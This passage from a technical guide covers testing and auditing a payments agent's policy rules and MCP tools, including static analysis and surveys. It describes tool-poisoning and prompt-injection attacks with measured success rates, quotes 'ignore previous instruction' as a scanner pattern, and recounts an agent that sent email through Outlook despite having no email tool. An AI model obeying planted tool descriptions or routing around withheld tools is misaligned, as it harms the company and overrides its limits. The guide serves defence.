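2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using only conditions from a list that a person has prepared. It does this five times, because its output varies.
3. **Resolve.** A program compares each candidate with the tools' definitions, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also drops candidates that most of the five runs didn't produce.
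4. **Materialize.** A program saves the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a record of every repair and rejection.

The third pass uses no model or solver. It needs only the tools' definitions and two tables. One table lists the tools that can make each condition true, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads.

The worst fault came from a retail policy that told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could have got anywhere. Let *G* be the tools that a rule blocks until condition *c* is true, and *E*(*c*) the tools that can make *c* true. If *G* contains all of *E*(*c*), the agent is stuck. NOMOS repairs the rule by removing those tools from *G*:

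*G*′ = *G* \ *E*(*c*).

The payments agent could have the same fault. A rule that blocks all tools until `search_invoices` has returned an invoice would also block `search_invoices`.

Yu and colleagues compiled two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and counted the faults in the candidates.

| Fault | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
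|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever make the condition true | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

Of the 79 airline candidates, 10 became rules, and NOMOS merged 42 and rejected 27. Of the 53 retail candidates, 5 became rules, and NOMOS merged 45 and rejected 3. The low share that became rules understates how well the model did, because most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five runs.

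The checks still matter. When Yu and colleagues switched them all off in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't function. A stronger model also produced faulty rules. Six of its 91 candidate rules for the airline read an argument that the tool didn't have, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer logged in, although the airline agent has no login tool.

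A missing argument can also make a rule too lenient. In tests on AgentDojo, one rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients. It read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule never applied and raised no error. On the Slack tasks, the same kind of mismatch let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. After NOMOS added a check for such mismatches and repaired the rule, none of the attacks succeeded.

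The payments agent is exposed to this because the company replaced `amount_eur` with `amount_cents` when it tightened the schema. An allow rule that still uses the old name would block every payment, which someone would notice at once, but a forbid rule with the same mistake might never block anything.

These checks test one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock in which each of two rules blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other rule.

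### Replaying recorded work

A rule can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong meaning. One telecom policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that bans payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them.

Yu and colleagues caught this mistake by replay. They took transcripts of an agent that had worked without rules, kept the tasks it had completed successfully, and ran the new rules over its calls. For each combination of rule and tool, they calculated

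refusal rate = calls the rule would refuse ÷ all calls to that tool.

The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. The same condition guarded a tool for reactivating a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so deleting the whole rule would have been a mistake.

NOMOS flags a combination only if its refusal rate is at least 90%, which is too lenient for a small set of payment tools. One airline rule refused 5 of 6 bookings without being flagged. That rule was probably right, since it required a fresh confirmation for each booking, but someone had to read the transcripts to know this. Another rule, against modifying basic-economy flights, also blocked customers who only wanted a different cabin, which the policy permits. Yu and colleagues found that error by reviewing individual refusals. Comparing the rule with their own hand-written version could not have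 exposed it, because both contained the same mistake. A company with four or five tools should have somebody read every refusal in a replay.

Replay also has limits that no threshold can fix. An agent can break the policy while completing a task, so some refusals in successful tasks are correct. A live agent would also react to a refusal, perhaps by asking the customer to confirm, but in a replay the recorded actions stay the same.

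The payments agent has no transcripts before launch, but the company has records of its last 1,000 supplier payments. It can turn each record into a call to `pay_supplier` and run the rules on those calls, with the invoice's status set to what it was just before the payment. If someone had confused cents and euros and made the cap too low, the rules would refuse most of the payments. The test wouldn't reveal a cap that was too high, because no payments would be refused.

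The records must also contain the facts that the rules depend on. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo's recordings against five general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment. Of the 123 normal runs, 36 (29.3%) violated the rules, and among the normal banking runs the share was 79.2%. This was mainly because AgentDojo gives users no way to approve anything, so every payment counted as unapproved. A company that replays payments without their approval records will get the same useless result.

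Kekatos and colleagues also tested a more specific rule, which flagged only payments to payees who hadn't appeared in earlier account data, and it did better. It flagged 24.0% of normal banking runs, compared with 44.0% for the general payment rule alone, though it also caught fewer of the successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). There were only 25 normal banking runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

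Kekatos and colleagues also compared two versions of this payee rule. On the original recordings, the two gave identical results. But when they planted a line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, the first version missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The second version, which accepted a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had made, missed none. This is a strong argument for including attacks in the replay, because normal work can't show which of two provenance conditions is safe.

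### Fewer violations, or just fewer calls

After testing the rules on recordings, Yu and colleagues ran live agents with and without them. They counted violations among state-changing calls using a separate set of hand-written rules, so that NOMOS wasn't evaluated against its own rules.

| Domain | Violations without the rules | Violations with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
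| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The number of airline calls also fell by two-thirds, because the rules blocked 226 attempts. An agent that does nothing has no violations, so a lower violation rate is an improvement only if the agent still does its job. The share of airline tasks it completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that difference could be due to chance. The share it completed in every one of two, three or four tries rose by 13 to 14 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In retail, the agent made almost as many calls as before, and its success rate didn't change significantly.

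The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the airline rate without rules drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the retail rate from 30.8% to 13.6%. The rules still help under this reading, but less. A company should settle such questions before testing to avoid arguing about the results.

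Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. Testing the existing rules can't reveal a missing one, so somebody has to go through the policy sentence by sentence and write down what enforces each.

### The rerun of Progent

Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, which writes its rules from the user's request, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Both systems used the same open-weight model.

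| Rules | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The first two columns come from 288 attacked runs and the last from 48 normal runs, three for each of 16 tasks. With so few tasks, the gap between 62.5% and 70.8% could be chance.

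Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't symmetrical. They could test only Progent's automatic version, because its public code contains no hand-written policies, and they had to adapt its settings to their model. The two systems also get their rules from different sources. AgentDojo has no written policy for NOMOS to use, so Yu and colleagues wrote one. They revised it after an early version blocked normal tasks, so the 70.8% is not a result on unseen tasks. They also have an interest in the outcome, because they were testing a rival's system against their own.

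Their explanation of Progent's failures is more convincing than the ranking. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded, 12 were in two tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill like last month's, and in the other, to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request contained an account number, so a rule derived from the request could not restrict the recipient, and it accepted the attacker's account. The other four attacks were in refund tasks where the request also lacked an account number.

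NOMOS's rule allowed payments only to payees the user had named or who were in the transaction history. This stopped the attacker, but in the task with the named file it also stopped the real payment, because the supplier's account number, like the attacker's, was only in the file. The payments agent avoids this because `pay_supplier` takes the account from the supplier's record. An employee must create that record before the agent can pay a new supplier.

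NOMOS's 0.0% also leaves out some losses. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone in the transaction history. The policy allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. Those payments came to $41,250, including four instalments of $10,000. A rule about known payees therefore needs a cap, a daily total and a check that the company owes the money.

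How much legitimate work such a rule blocks depends on the agent's job. On AgentDojo, NOMOS reduced the share of completed tasks by 5.0 percentage points for travel tasks and 22.5 points for office tasks. On Slack tasks, the share fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because users often want the agent to act on links and names it finds in messages, which attacks also try to make it do. A rule that works well for payments could make a messaging assistant useless, so a company should measure over-blocking separately for each agent.

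### Solvers and specifications

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates the policy into logical constraints and uses an SMT solver to check every tool call against them. A call goes ahead if some values of the remaining variables satisfy all the constraints, so a gap in the policy can let a call through.

Their airline policy permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking, along with a few other grounds. An AWS tool translated the first part as

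booked within 24 hours ⇒ cancellation permitted.

This is correct, but it doesn't prohibit anything. For a booking made last week the left side is false, so the constraint holds whatever the agent does, and the solver let cancellations through that the policy forbids. The policy also needs the reverse:

cancellation permitted ⇒ booked within 24 hours, or another listed ground applies.

"If an invoice is approved, the agent may pay it" has the same gap, and a test with an unapproved invoice would reveal it.

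Winston and colleagues tried four ways to translate the policy. A model working alone wrote code with syntax errors. When it could correct its errors, the code ran but left out essential rules. The AWS tool covered about 95% of the policy, according to a language model judge, but many of its rules were too loose. The version they finally used needed special instructions and manual corrections, some of which they found only by running the benchmark.

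With this version, invalid calls fell from about half of all state-changing calls to 29%, though the agent also made fewer correct ones. NOMOS's 2.6% on the same airline tasks isn't comparable, because the models and the definition of a violation differed. A clear weakness of the solver method is that a language model extracts the facts for each check from the conversation, and the solver can't detect when one is wrong. NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

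Solvers may be more useful before launch. *MANTRA* (2026) uses one to search for sequences of tool calls on which a set of compliance checks and a model of the workflow disagree. Each sequence it finds can become a test case. Formal methods still need human review. In *Soteria* (2026), which formally verifies an agent's plans, the researchers had to correct some of their policy specifications and add missing ones while auditing their results.

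Another approach is to test whole runs of the agent. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, state what must be true throughout a run, and a program checks the recording. In their notation, a requirement for the payments agent could be:

```
G (call[name] = pay_supplier -> O return[name] = search_invoices)
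```

`G` means "at every point" and `O` means "at this point or earlier", so every payment must follow a completed search. The notation can compare values only with fixed ones, so this line accepts a search for any invoice. A tester who knows the invoice number in advance can add it to the line.

Checking the whole run can catch violations that leave no trace in the final state. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a script creates a forbidden folder and a later step deletes it. `write_report` could likewise overwrite an old report and then restore it. Fu and colleagues built 200 normal and 800 attack tasks for this kind of testing, and found that agents still behaved insecurely even with strong defences.

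### A test set for the payments agent

Each test needs a starting state, a call and an expected result. A correct refusal counts as a pass, as it does in *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a set of automated tests for agents written in Java. The first tests use values just below, at and above each limit.

| Limit | Below | At | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest payment, 1 cent | 0: refuse | 1: pay | 2: pay |
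| Largest payment, 500,000 cents | 499,999: pay | 500,000: pay | 500,001: refuse |
| Search results, at most 50 | 49: return | 50: return | 51: refuse |
| Digits in an invoice number, 4 to 6 | 3: refuse | 4 and 6: accept | 7: refuse |
| Calls in a day, at most 8 | 7th: accept | 8th: accept | 9th: refuse |

The test copy of the accounting system needs an approved invoice for each of these amounts. Otherwise `pay_supplier` will reject the call because the amount doesn't match the invoice, and the test won't show whether the cap works.

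The expected result should include which check refuses the call. The company has set the cap in both the tool's schema and the gateway. If the gateway blocks a payment of 500,001 cents, the call never reaches the tool, so the test would pass even if the tool's own cap were missing. The tester should also send calls directly to the tool.

For the daily total of 20,000 euros, the company can use five invoices of 4,500 euros from five suppliers:

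1. The first four payments go through and add up to 18,000 euros.
2. The fifth would bring the total to 22,500 euros, so the tool refuses it.
3. A payment of 2,000 euros goes through and brings the total to exactly 20,000. If the tool refuses it, it has probably counted the fifth payment by mistake.
4. A payment of one cent fails.

This takes seven calls, so the limit of eight doesn't interfere. The tester should then repeat the test on a fresh copy, sending the fourth and fifth payments at the same moment. Exactly one should succeed. A second repeat should start a new session after the third payment to check that the total doesn't return to zero. A third should move the test system's clock forward 24 hours and check that payments work again.

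The remaining tests come from the specification sheet and the rules. Each changes one thing about a valid payment:

- nobody has approved the invoice;
- the company has already paid it;
- it belongs to a different supplier;
- no search in this run returned its number;
- the supplier is S-0377, the one in the legal dispute.

The first four should fail, and the fifth should go to an employee. For `write_report`, the tester should try to save a report under an existing name.

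These tests show what the rules do with a bad call, but not how often the agent will make one. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the two by recording each call the model makes and trying the same call under several sets of permissions. Five small models made 2,054 calls outside their task after reading planted instructions. With broad permissions, 1,649 of these calls succeeded. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to the rules, so the rules should not be credited with stopping them. With permissions limited to the task, none of the 2,054 calls succeeded.

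The limited permissions also refused none of the 2,463 legitimate calls in the same runs. This result is less impressive because the permissions for every scenario were written by hand, and a company rarely knows so exactly what a task needs. The method is still well suited to comparing an old policy with a new one, because any difference in the results must come from the policies. It can't show what the agent does after a refusal, so Hagverdiyev tested that separately by letting the models continue.

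When a test or a real incident exposes a fault, the company should keep its recording of the failure as a permanent test. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to rerun only the part that has changed and take everything else from the recording. The outcome then doesn't depend on whether the model repeats its mistake.

### The same action through another tool

All of these tests use the tools that the company gave the agent. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg (2026) retells a story from a conference about an agent that had no email tool. When an employee wanted to send an email, the agent wrote a script that sent it through Outlook with the employee's own access. The company could not have caught this by testing the agent's email tool, because the agent did not have one.

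Greenberg recommends starting from the action and listing every way the agent could perform it, such as a shell, a signed-in browser or an access token. For each route, the tester should record which identity the receiving service sees, because that determines what the service will permit.

For the payments agent, the action to test is a transfer. Using the agent's account and the bank's test system, the tester should try to send one cent in each of these ways:

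- through the bank's website, in any browser the agent can control;
- from a command shell, with any bank key that the agent's account can read;
- through the accounting system's own payment function, if it has one.

All of these attempts should fail. If one succeeds, another gateway rule won't help, because the call never passes through the gateway. The company has to remove the browser session or the key, or have the bank refuse transfers from that identity. It should test email the same way, since removing `send_email` achieves little if the agent can still reach a mail program.

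## Reading a tool's code and description for hidden connections and writes

The tests so far can't show whether `write_report` also sends a copy of each report to a stranger. To find out, somebody has to read its code without running it, which engineers call static analysis. The audit also has to cover the tool's description, because the model reads it as instructions.

### The order of the audit

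Suppose a contractor has written `write_report`, whose main function is shown below. `plainchart` is an invented package that draws bar charts in plain text.

```python
from pathlib import Path
import plainchart

FOLDER = Path("/srv/payment-reports")

@mcp.tool()
def write_report(name: str, summary: str, amounts: dict[str, int]) -> str:
    """Save one summary of the payments made in one run."""
    chart = plainchart.bars(amounts)
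    target = FOLDER / f"{name}.txt"
    target.write_text(summary + "\n\n" + chart)
    return f"Saved {target.name}"
```

The auditor first gets the exact version of the files that the company will install. A link in a public registry is a poor substitute. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) found 1,379 dead links in four registries of MCP servers. For 212 of these links, the developer's GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register the account name and publish other code at the address in the registry. Similar names can also cause mistakes. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in an affix such as "-mcp", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages came from different developers.

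Next, the auditor lists every package the code uses, including the packages those packages use, and every script that runs on installation. It's safest to unpack the files without installing them, because an install script would run before anyone had read it. `write_report` has no install script and one outside dependency, `plainchart`.

The auditor then searches for every point where the code could reach or change something outside itself.

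| Look for | Examples in Python | Found in `write_report` |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | `requests.get`, `urllib.request.urlopen`, `socket` | None |
| Writes and deletions | `open` in a writing mode, `write_text`, `unlink` | `write_text` |
| New processes | `subprocess.run`, `os.system` | None |
| Credentials | `os.getenv`, reading a key file | None |
| Code chosen at run time | `eval`, `exec`, `importlib` | None |

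The last row matters because code of that kind can do anything listed in the other four rows. The search finds no connection to the internal file server, although the specification sheet lists one. The search result is correct because the reports folder is on that server and the operating system, not the tool's code, makes the connection.

The auditor then traces each argument to the points found. `summary` ends up as text in the file, which is harmless. `name` becomes part of the path, and nothing checks it first. `amounts` goes to `plainchart`, which returns a chart that goes into the file.

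Finally, the auditor compares the effects in the code with the declared ones. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a side effect as undeclared if the code produces it and the description doesn't disclose it. The same test works with a specification sheet. Let *D* be the set of effects that the sheet declares and *F* the set that the auditor finds. The undeclared effects are

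*F* \ *D*,

and if this set isn't empty, somebody has to change the code or the sheet. The reverse difference, *D* \ *F*, is useful too. An effect that the sheet declares but the auditor can't find means either that the tool asks for more access than it needs or that the auditor has overlooked some code.

The sheet for `write_report` declares one effect, creating a new file in the payment-reports folder. The code can do two more things. `write_text` replaces an existing file without warning, and an unchecked `name` can lead to a file in another folder. The gateway's rule on report names and the tool's restricted account should stop both, but someone may later reuse the tool without either, so the contractor should correct the code:

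```python
    if not re.fullmatch(r"payments-[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}", name):
        raise ValueError("`name` must look like payments-2026-10-07.")
    target = FOLDER / f"{name}.txt"
    with target.open("x") as file:
        file.write(summary + "\n\n" + chart)
```

The mode `"x"` creates a file and fails if one with that name already exists.

### Pattern matching, taint analysis and model review

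An auditor can read a dozen lines of code without help, but a real server may have tens of thousands. Software can do much of the searching, and the three main methods find different things in `write_report`.

**Pattern matching** searches the text or structure of the code for a predefined list of calls. If the list includes `write_text`, the search finds the write in the original version within seconds. If the list has only `open` in a writing mode, the search misses it. If both calls are on the list, the search can't distinguish the faulty version from the corrected one, because it doesn't track where the path came from. Its results are best used as a list of places in the code to read.

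**Taint analysis** follows values through the program. It needs three lists: sources, where untrusted values enter; sinks, where a value could do harm; and sanitizers, which are checks or conversions that make a value safe. The software builds a graph in which an edge from one point to another means that a value can flow between them. It raises an alert if some path leads from a source to a sink without passing a sanitizer. In the original `write_report` the path is

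`name` → `f"{name}.txt"` → `target` → `write_text`.

The argument `name` is the source and `write_text` is the sink. The corrected version has a check between them, so the alert should disappear if the software recognises `re.fullmatch` as a sanitizer. Otherwise, the alert remains and someone has to dismiss it by hand.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) applies this method to MCP servers. The sources are the arguments of each tool, and the sinks are functions that run shell commands, fetch web addresses or open files. An ordinary alert gives a file and a line but doesn't identify the tool at fault, so a second pass matches each alert to the function that contains it and then to a tool. On 130 servers with known vulnerabilities, the full system missed 10, and without the second pass it missed 45.

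Taint analysis would not report that `write_report` overwrites old files, because that fault does not depend on where a value came from. It can also miss a deliberate leak, such as code that always uploads the report to the same web address, if it checks only for arguments that can determine the address. To find that leak, the auditor has to treat confidential data as the source and any outgoing connection as the sink.

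**Model-assisted review** uses a language model to check whether a tool's description matches its code. DCIChecker, a system by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, collects the tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels deep), and a list of sensitive calls with their arguments. It then prompts the model with two opposite questions, whether the description is consistent with the code and whether it is inconsistent. If the answers contradict each other, the model makes the final decision based on both explanations.

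The wording of the question makes a surprisingly large difference. This table shows the results for 400 real, hand-labelled tools.

| Question | Share of alerts that were right | Share of mismatches found |
|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Is it inconsistent? | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with a decision if they differ | 96.0% | 97.5% |

A company that only asks a model whether a tool does what it claims may therefore miss half of the mismatches. For `write_report`, a model could easily answer yes, since the code saves a summary. The company is more likely to learn about the overwriting if it asks what the code does that the description leaves out.

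The 97.5% figure is too optimistic for ordinary use. The sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged, 8 of them wrongly, and 200 that it had not flagged, including 5 mismatches it had missed. In the full survey, unflagged tools outnumbered flagged ones by about eight to one. If 2.5% of those unflagged tools are also mismatches, DCIChecker missed nearly 400 mismatches and found about 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses, but the method is still clearly useful.

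A tool's author can also try to influence a reviewing model by addressing it directly in the text it reads, including comments in the code. A favourable review from a model therefore shouldn't be enough to approve a tool.

### Descriptions that act as instructions

MCP's Python library uses the line in triple quotation marks in the snippet as the tool's description, which the model reads, unless the developer supplies a separate one. A programmer who edits that line as a comment for colleagues also changes the agent's instructions. Of the 19,200 tools that Shi, Zhang and colleagues collected, 2,170 had no description, possibly because their developers didn't know how the library produces one.

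In tool poisoning, an attacker publishes a tool whose description contains an instruction about something else, such as a different tool or a private file. The application loads the description into the model's context when it connects to the server, so the instruction can take effect even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Suppose the payments agent gets a currency converter whose description contains an instruction to add a certain invoice to every payment run. The agent might then pay that invoice through the genuine `pay_supplier`. An auditor who checked only the converter's code would find correct arithmetic and miss the instruction.

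*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works. Its 1,348 test cases were built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and each combined an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. Language models helped write the cases, and people checked them. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the planted instruction. The tests covered 20 model settings, with some models counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

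The average success rate was 36.5%.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-8b with reasoning | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8b without reasoning | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-14b without reasoning | 5.1% |

The most successful attacks changed an argument of a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. These worked 46.7% of the time on average. They would be less harmful to the payments agent, because its model doesn't choose the bank account.

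Most of the attacks that failed were not stopped by the model noticing them. The model more commonly ignored the planted text than refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues didn't count as a success for the attacker but which is still unsafe.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to poison. Their results for reasoning support this, since all four Qwen3 models they tested with and without reasoning did much worse with it. The results for size are less clear, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was safer than the 8-billion one, and the largest was safer than the 32-billion one, whether or not reasoning was switched on.

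These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates can't be applied to current ones. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all attacks in its developer's injection tests, but resistance to one kind of injection doesn't establish resistance to another. Wang and colleagues took attacks that an older benchmark plants in tool results and put them in tool descriptions instead. The success rate against Qwen3-8b was 0.1%, while their own attacks reached 41.8% on the same model. A company should separately test the model it plans to use against poisoned descriptions.

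A tool's description can also cause harm without an attacker. Li and Gao found a tool that lists emails, but its description contained an instruction, marked as important, to use a second tool that removes the email from the inbox. A reviewer who read only the first tool's code would correctly call it read-only, but an agent following the description would still remove messages from the inbox.

The auditor should therefore read each definition, including the descriptions of individual parameters, as if the model will follow it literally. The auditor should get this text from the server itself, because some applications show users only the server's name and connection status. A description needs to explain what its tool does and when to use it. If it mentions other tools, files, credentials or the order of unrelated steps, the specification sheet should give a reason.

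When software searches a tool's description for suspicious phrases and finds none, that is weak evidence that the tool is safe. Li and Gao searched for combinations of synonyms for the words in "ignore previous instruction", along with labels that demand attention. The search flagged only 18 servers, most of them demonstrations published for teaching. But an attacker loses little by leaving such phrases out, since adding them to the attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

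A company with few tools has a simple remedy, which is to write its own descriptions for them. A gateway that already filters the list of tools can also replace each server's descriptions with the company's. The model then never reads the publisher's text, so later changes to that text don't affect the agent. Somebody has to maintain the replacements, which is reasonable for four tools but not for four hundred.

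### Reading a skill

A skill needs the same kind of reading, but more of it, because its text may run to many pages and consists almost entirely of instructions. The scripts in a skill are ordinary code, so the auditor can apply the five steps above to them. For the text, the auditor can list every tool, command, file and web address it mentions, treat each as an effect, and compare it with the declared effects.

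Suppose the payments agent loads a skill for matching invoices to purchase orders, and one step is to save a copy of the matched invoices in the team's shared folder. This write is undeclared, and it doesn't appear in any script because the agent would carry it out with whatever file tool it has. The step doesn't look malicious, and the author probably meant it as a convenience, but it would let the whole team read confidential prices.

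A skill that tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page is a bigger problem. Whoever controls the page can change it after the audit, so the agent may follow instructions that no one has audited. The company should copy the page into the skill and audit it there, or remove the step.

The skills flagged in the Ox Security study more often contained injected instructions than code that ran on installation, so scanning only the scripts would miss much of the danger. Listing the tools and addresses a skill mentions won't catch everything either, so the agent's permissions still matter. An injected instruction can do much less harm if the agent has no shell, no email tool and no free choice of folder.

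### What the surveys found

Several groups have run such methods on thousands of public servers. Their headline numbers differ enormously, mainly because they count different things.

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran two code analysers on a set of popular Python servers and a third on some of them.

| Study | Sample | Result of the scan | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
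| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars | 191 repositories with at least one weakness; 15,962 findings | No count |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities | All 106, by running an attack |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four registries | 833 servers for their code, 18 for their descriptions | 37 of 41 code cases checked by hand |
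| Shi, Zhang and colleagues | 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers | 1,907 tools that don't match their description | 192 of 200 checked by hand |

Kumar and colleagues report a weakness in 86% of the repositories they studied, while Sun and colleagues confirmed a vulnerability in at most 0.3% of theirs. Neither figure is the chance that a given server is dangerous.

The 86% counts anything that an analyser flagged. Over half of the findings concern missing or faulty authentication and authorisation, which are serious on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. But many MCP servers run on the user's own machine, where, as Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design*, remote networks can't reach them, so a missing login may not matter. A language model drafted the search queries for one of the analysers. Kumar and colleagues say they checked that these queries ran properly, but they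 don't report how often the findings were correct. The flagged repositories average 84 findings each, far more than a small team can investigate for every tool it wants to use.

The 106 vulnerabilities are a minimum, because Sun and colleagues looked for only three kinds of fault, in which an argument reaches a shell command, a web address or a file path. They counted a case only when a prompt led an agent to call the tool, the harmful value reached the sink, and the attack had a visible effect. That is very strong proof by the field's standards as of September, and 67 of the cases have an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The search excluded other kinds of fault, such as SQL injection. It also excluded tools that are meant to run any command, though such a tool could still be entirely wrong for the payments agent.

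Sun and colleagues also compared their system with two scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had judged free of such faults.

| Scanner | False alarms among 130 sound servers | Missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 |
| Cisco AI Defense | 32 | 95 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 | 83 |

This comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%, instead of 8% of the full set. The gap is still large. Sun and colleagues plausibly attribute Cisco's result to its model judging tools by their descriptions instead of their code. That would make powerful but sound tools look dangerous and hide faults deep in the code.

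Li and Gao scanned code and descriptions from only four of the six registries in their study, which is often cited for its 67,057 registry entries. Depending on the registry, 1.2% to 4.4% of servers were flagged for their code. The hand-check covered one registry. The total of 833 may count some servers twice because registries overlap.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues' survey, the most relevant on hidden connections and writes, found that about 10% of tools didn't match their descriptions. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code could do, which wastes the agent's time but is rarely a security problem. Undeclared side effects, such as saving data, changing permissions or sending information out, were the main fault in 24.8% of the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools (2.5% of the total). Many of these are probably not malicious. In one illustration, a weather tool also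 stores the city the user asked about and reports it to an analytics service, which a developer might consider normal.

About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, and tools on the same server tended to share the same fault. An undeclared write in one tool is therefore a reason to look more closely at that developer's other tools.

Ordinary security scanners can't replace comparing a tool's code with its description. Semgrep, a pattern-based scanner, flagged 5 of the 197 confirmed mismatches in the hand-labelled sample, and Bandit, a similar program for Python, flagged 34. Both look for weaknesses in code, so they can miss a well-written upload to an undeclared address.

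### What reading the code can miss

Most analysers support only a few languages. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a study of data flows in MCP servers, found that nearly 80% of the servers it collected were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, so about a fifth were in languages that many analysers can't read. Support for a language can also be incomplete. The static scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) flagged both Python servers in a collection of deliberately vulnerable servers, but none of the seven JavaScript ones. "No findings" can therefore mean that the analyser couldn't read the code, so the audit record should list the files each analyser processed.

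Some tools get the address they connect to only when they run, from a settings file, an environment variable or an earlier response. An auditor reading the code can then tell that the tool connects to something, but not to what. If a server runs on its publisher's machines, even that is uncertain, because the live version may differ from the public code. Padilla says the difference may come from an older or newer version, added software layers or the operator's own settings.

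False alarms are a problem too, because they take time away from real findings. The corrected `write_report` must still open a file for writing, so a pattern matcher will flag it in every future audit. The auditor can record an exception and explain why the finding is acceptable, but the exception should apply only to that line and that purpose. If it covers the whole file, it will also hide the next write somebody adds.

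Dependencies are the largest gap in the example. The audit of `write_report` found the file write and both faults in it, but missed a connection made by `plainchart`. When `plainchart` draws a chart, it sends the chart's data to its developer as a usage report, at an address it reads from a settings file. Here, that data is `amounts`, which contains the suppliers' names and what the company paid them.

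None of the three methods was likely to find this. The pattern matcher searched only the contractor's code, the taint analysis didn't list `plainchart.bars` as a sink, and the reviewing model received only the project's own functions. Research systems have the same limit. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *My Credentials, Please* that their scan of MCP servers doesn't fully analyse the code inside dependencies.

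The auditor could extend the search to `plainchart` and every package it uses. This is worth doing for one small package, and would probably find the networking call, though not the address. For a server with hundreds of dependencies, it would produce a long list of connections, many in code that the tool never runs. The audit record for `write_report` should at least list `plainchart` as unread, so that nobody takes the lack of findings to mean that the package was checked and found clean.

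## Running a tool in isolation to record its connections and writes

The code audit missed a network connection made by `write_report` because the call was in a package that nobody had read. Running the tool can reveal such a connection no matter which file contains the call. The auditor installs the tool on a disposable machine, calls it many times, records what it does to files and the network, and picks out anything the specification sheet doesn't declare.

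### Preparing the machine

The tool may be hostile, so it shouldn't run on anyone's laptop. A container is the usual choice, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Each run starts from the same saved image, so earlier tests don't affect later ones.

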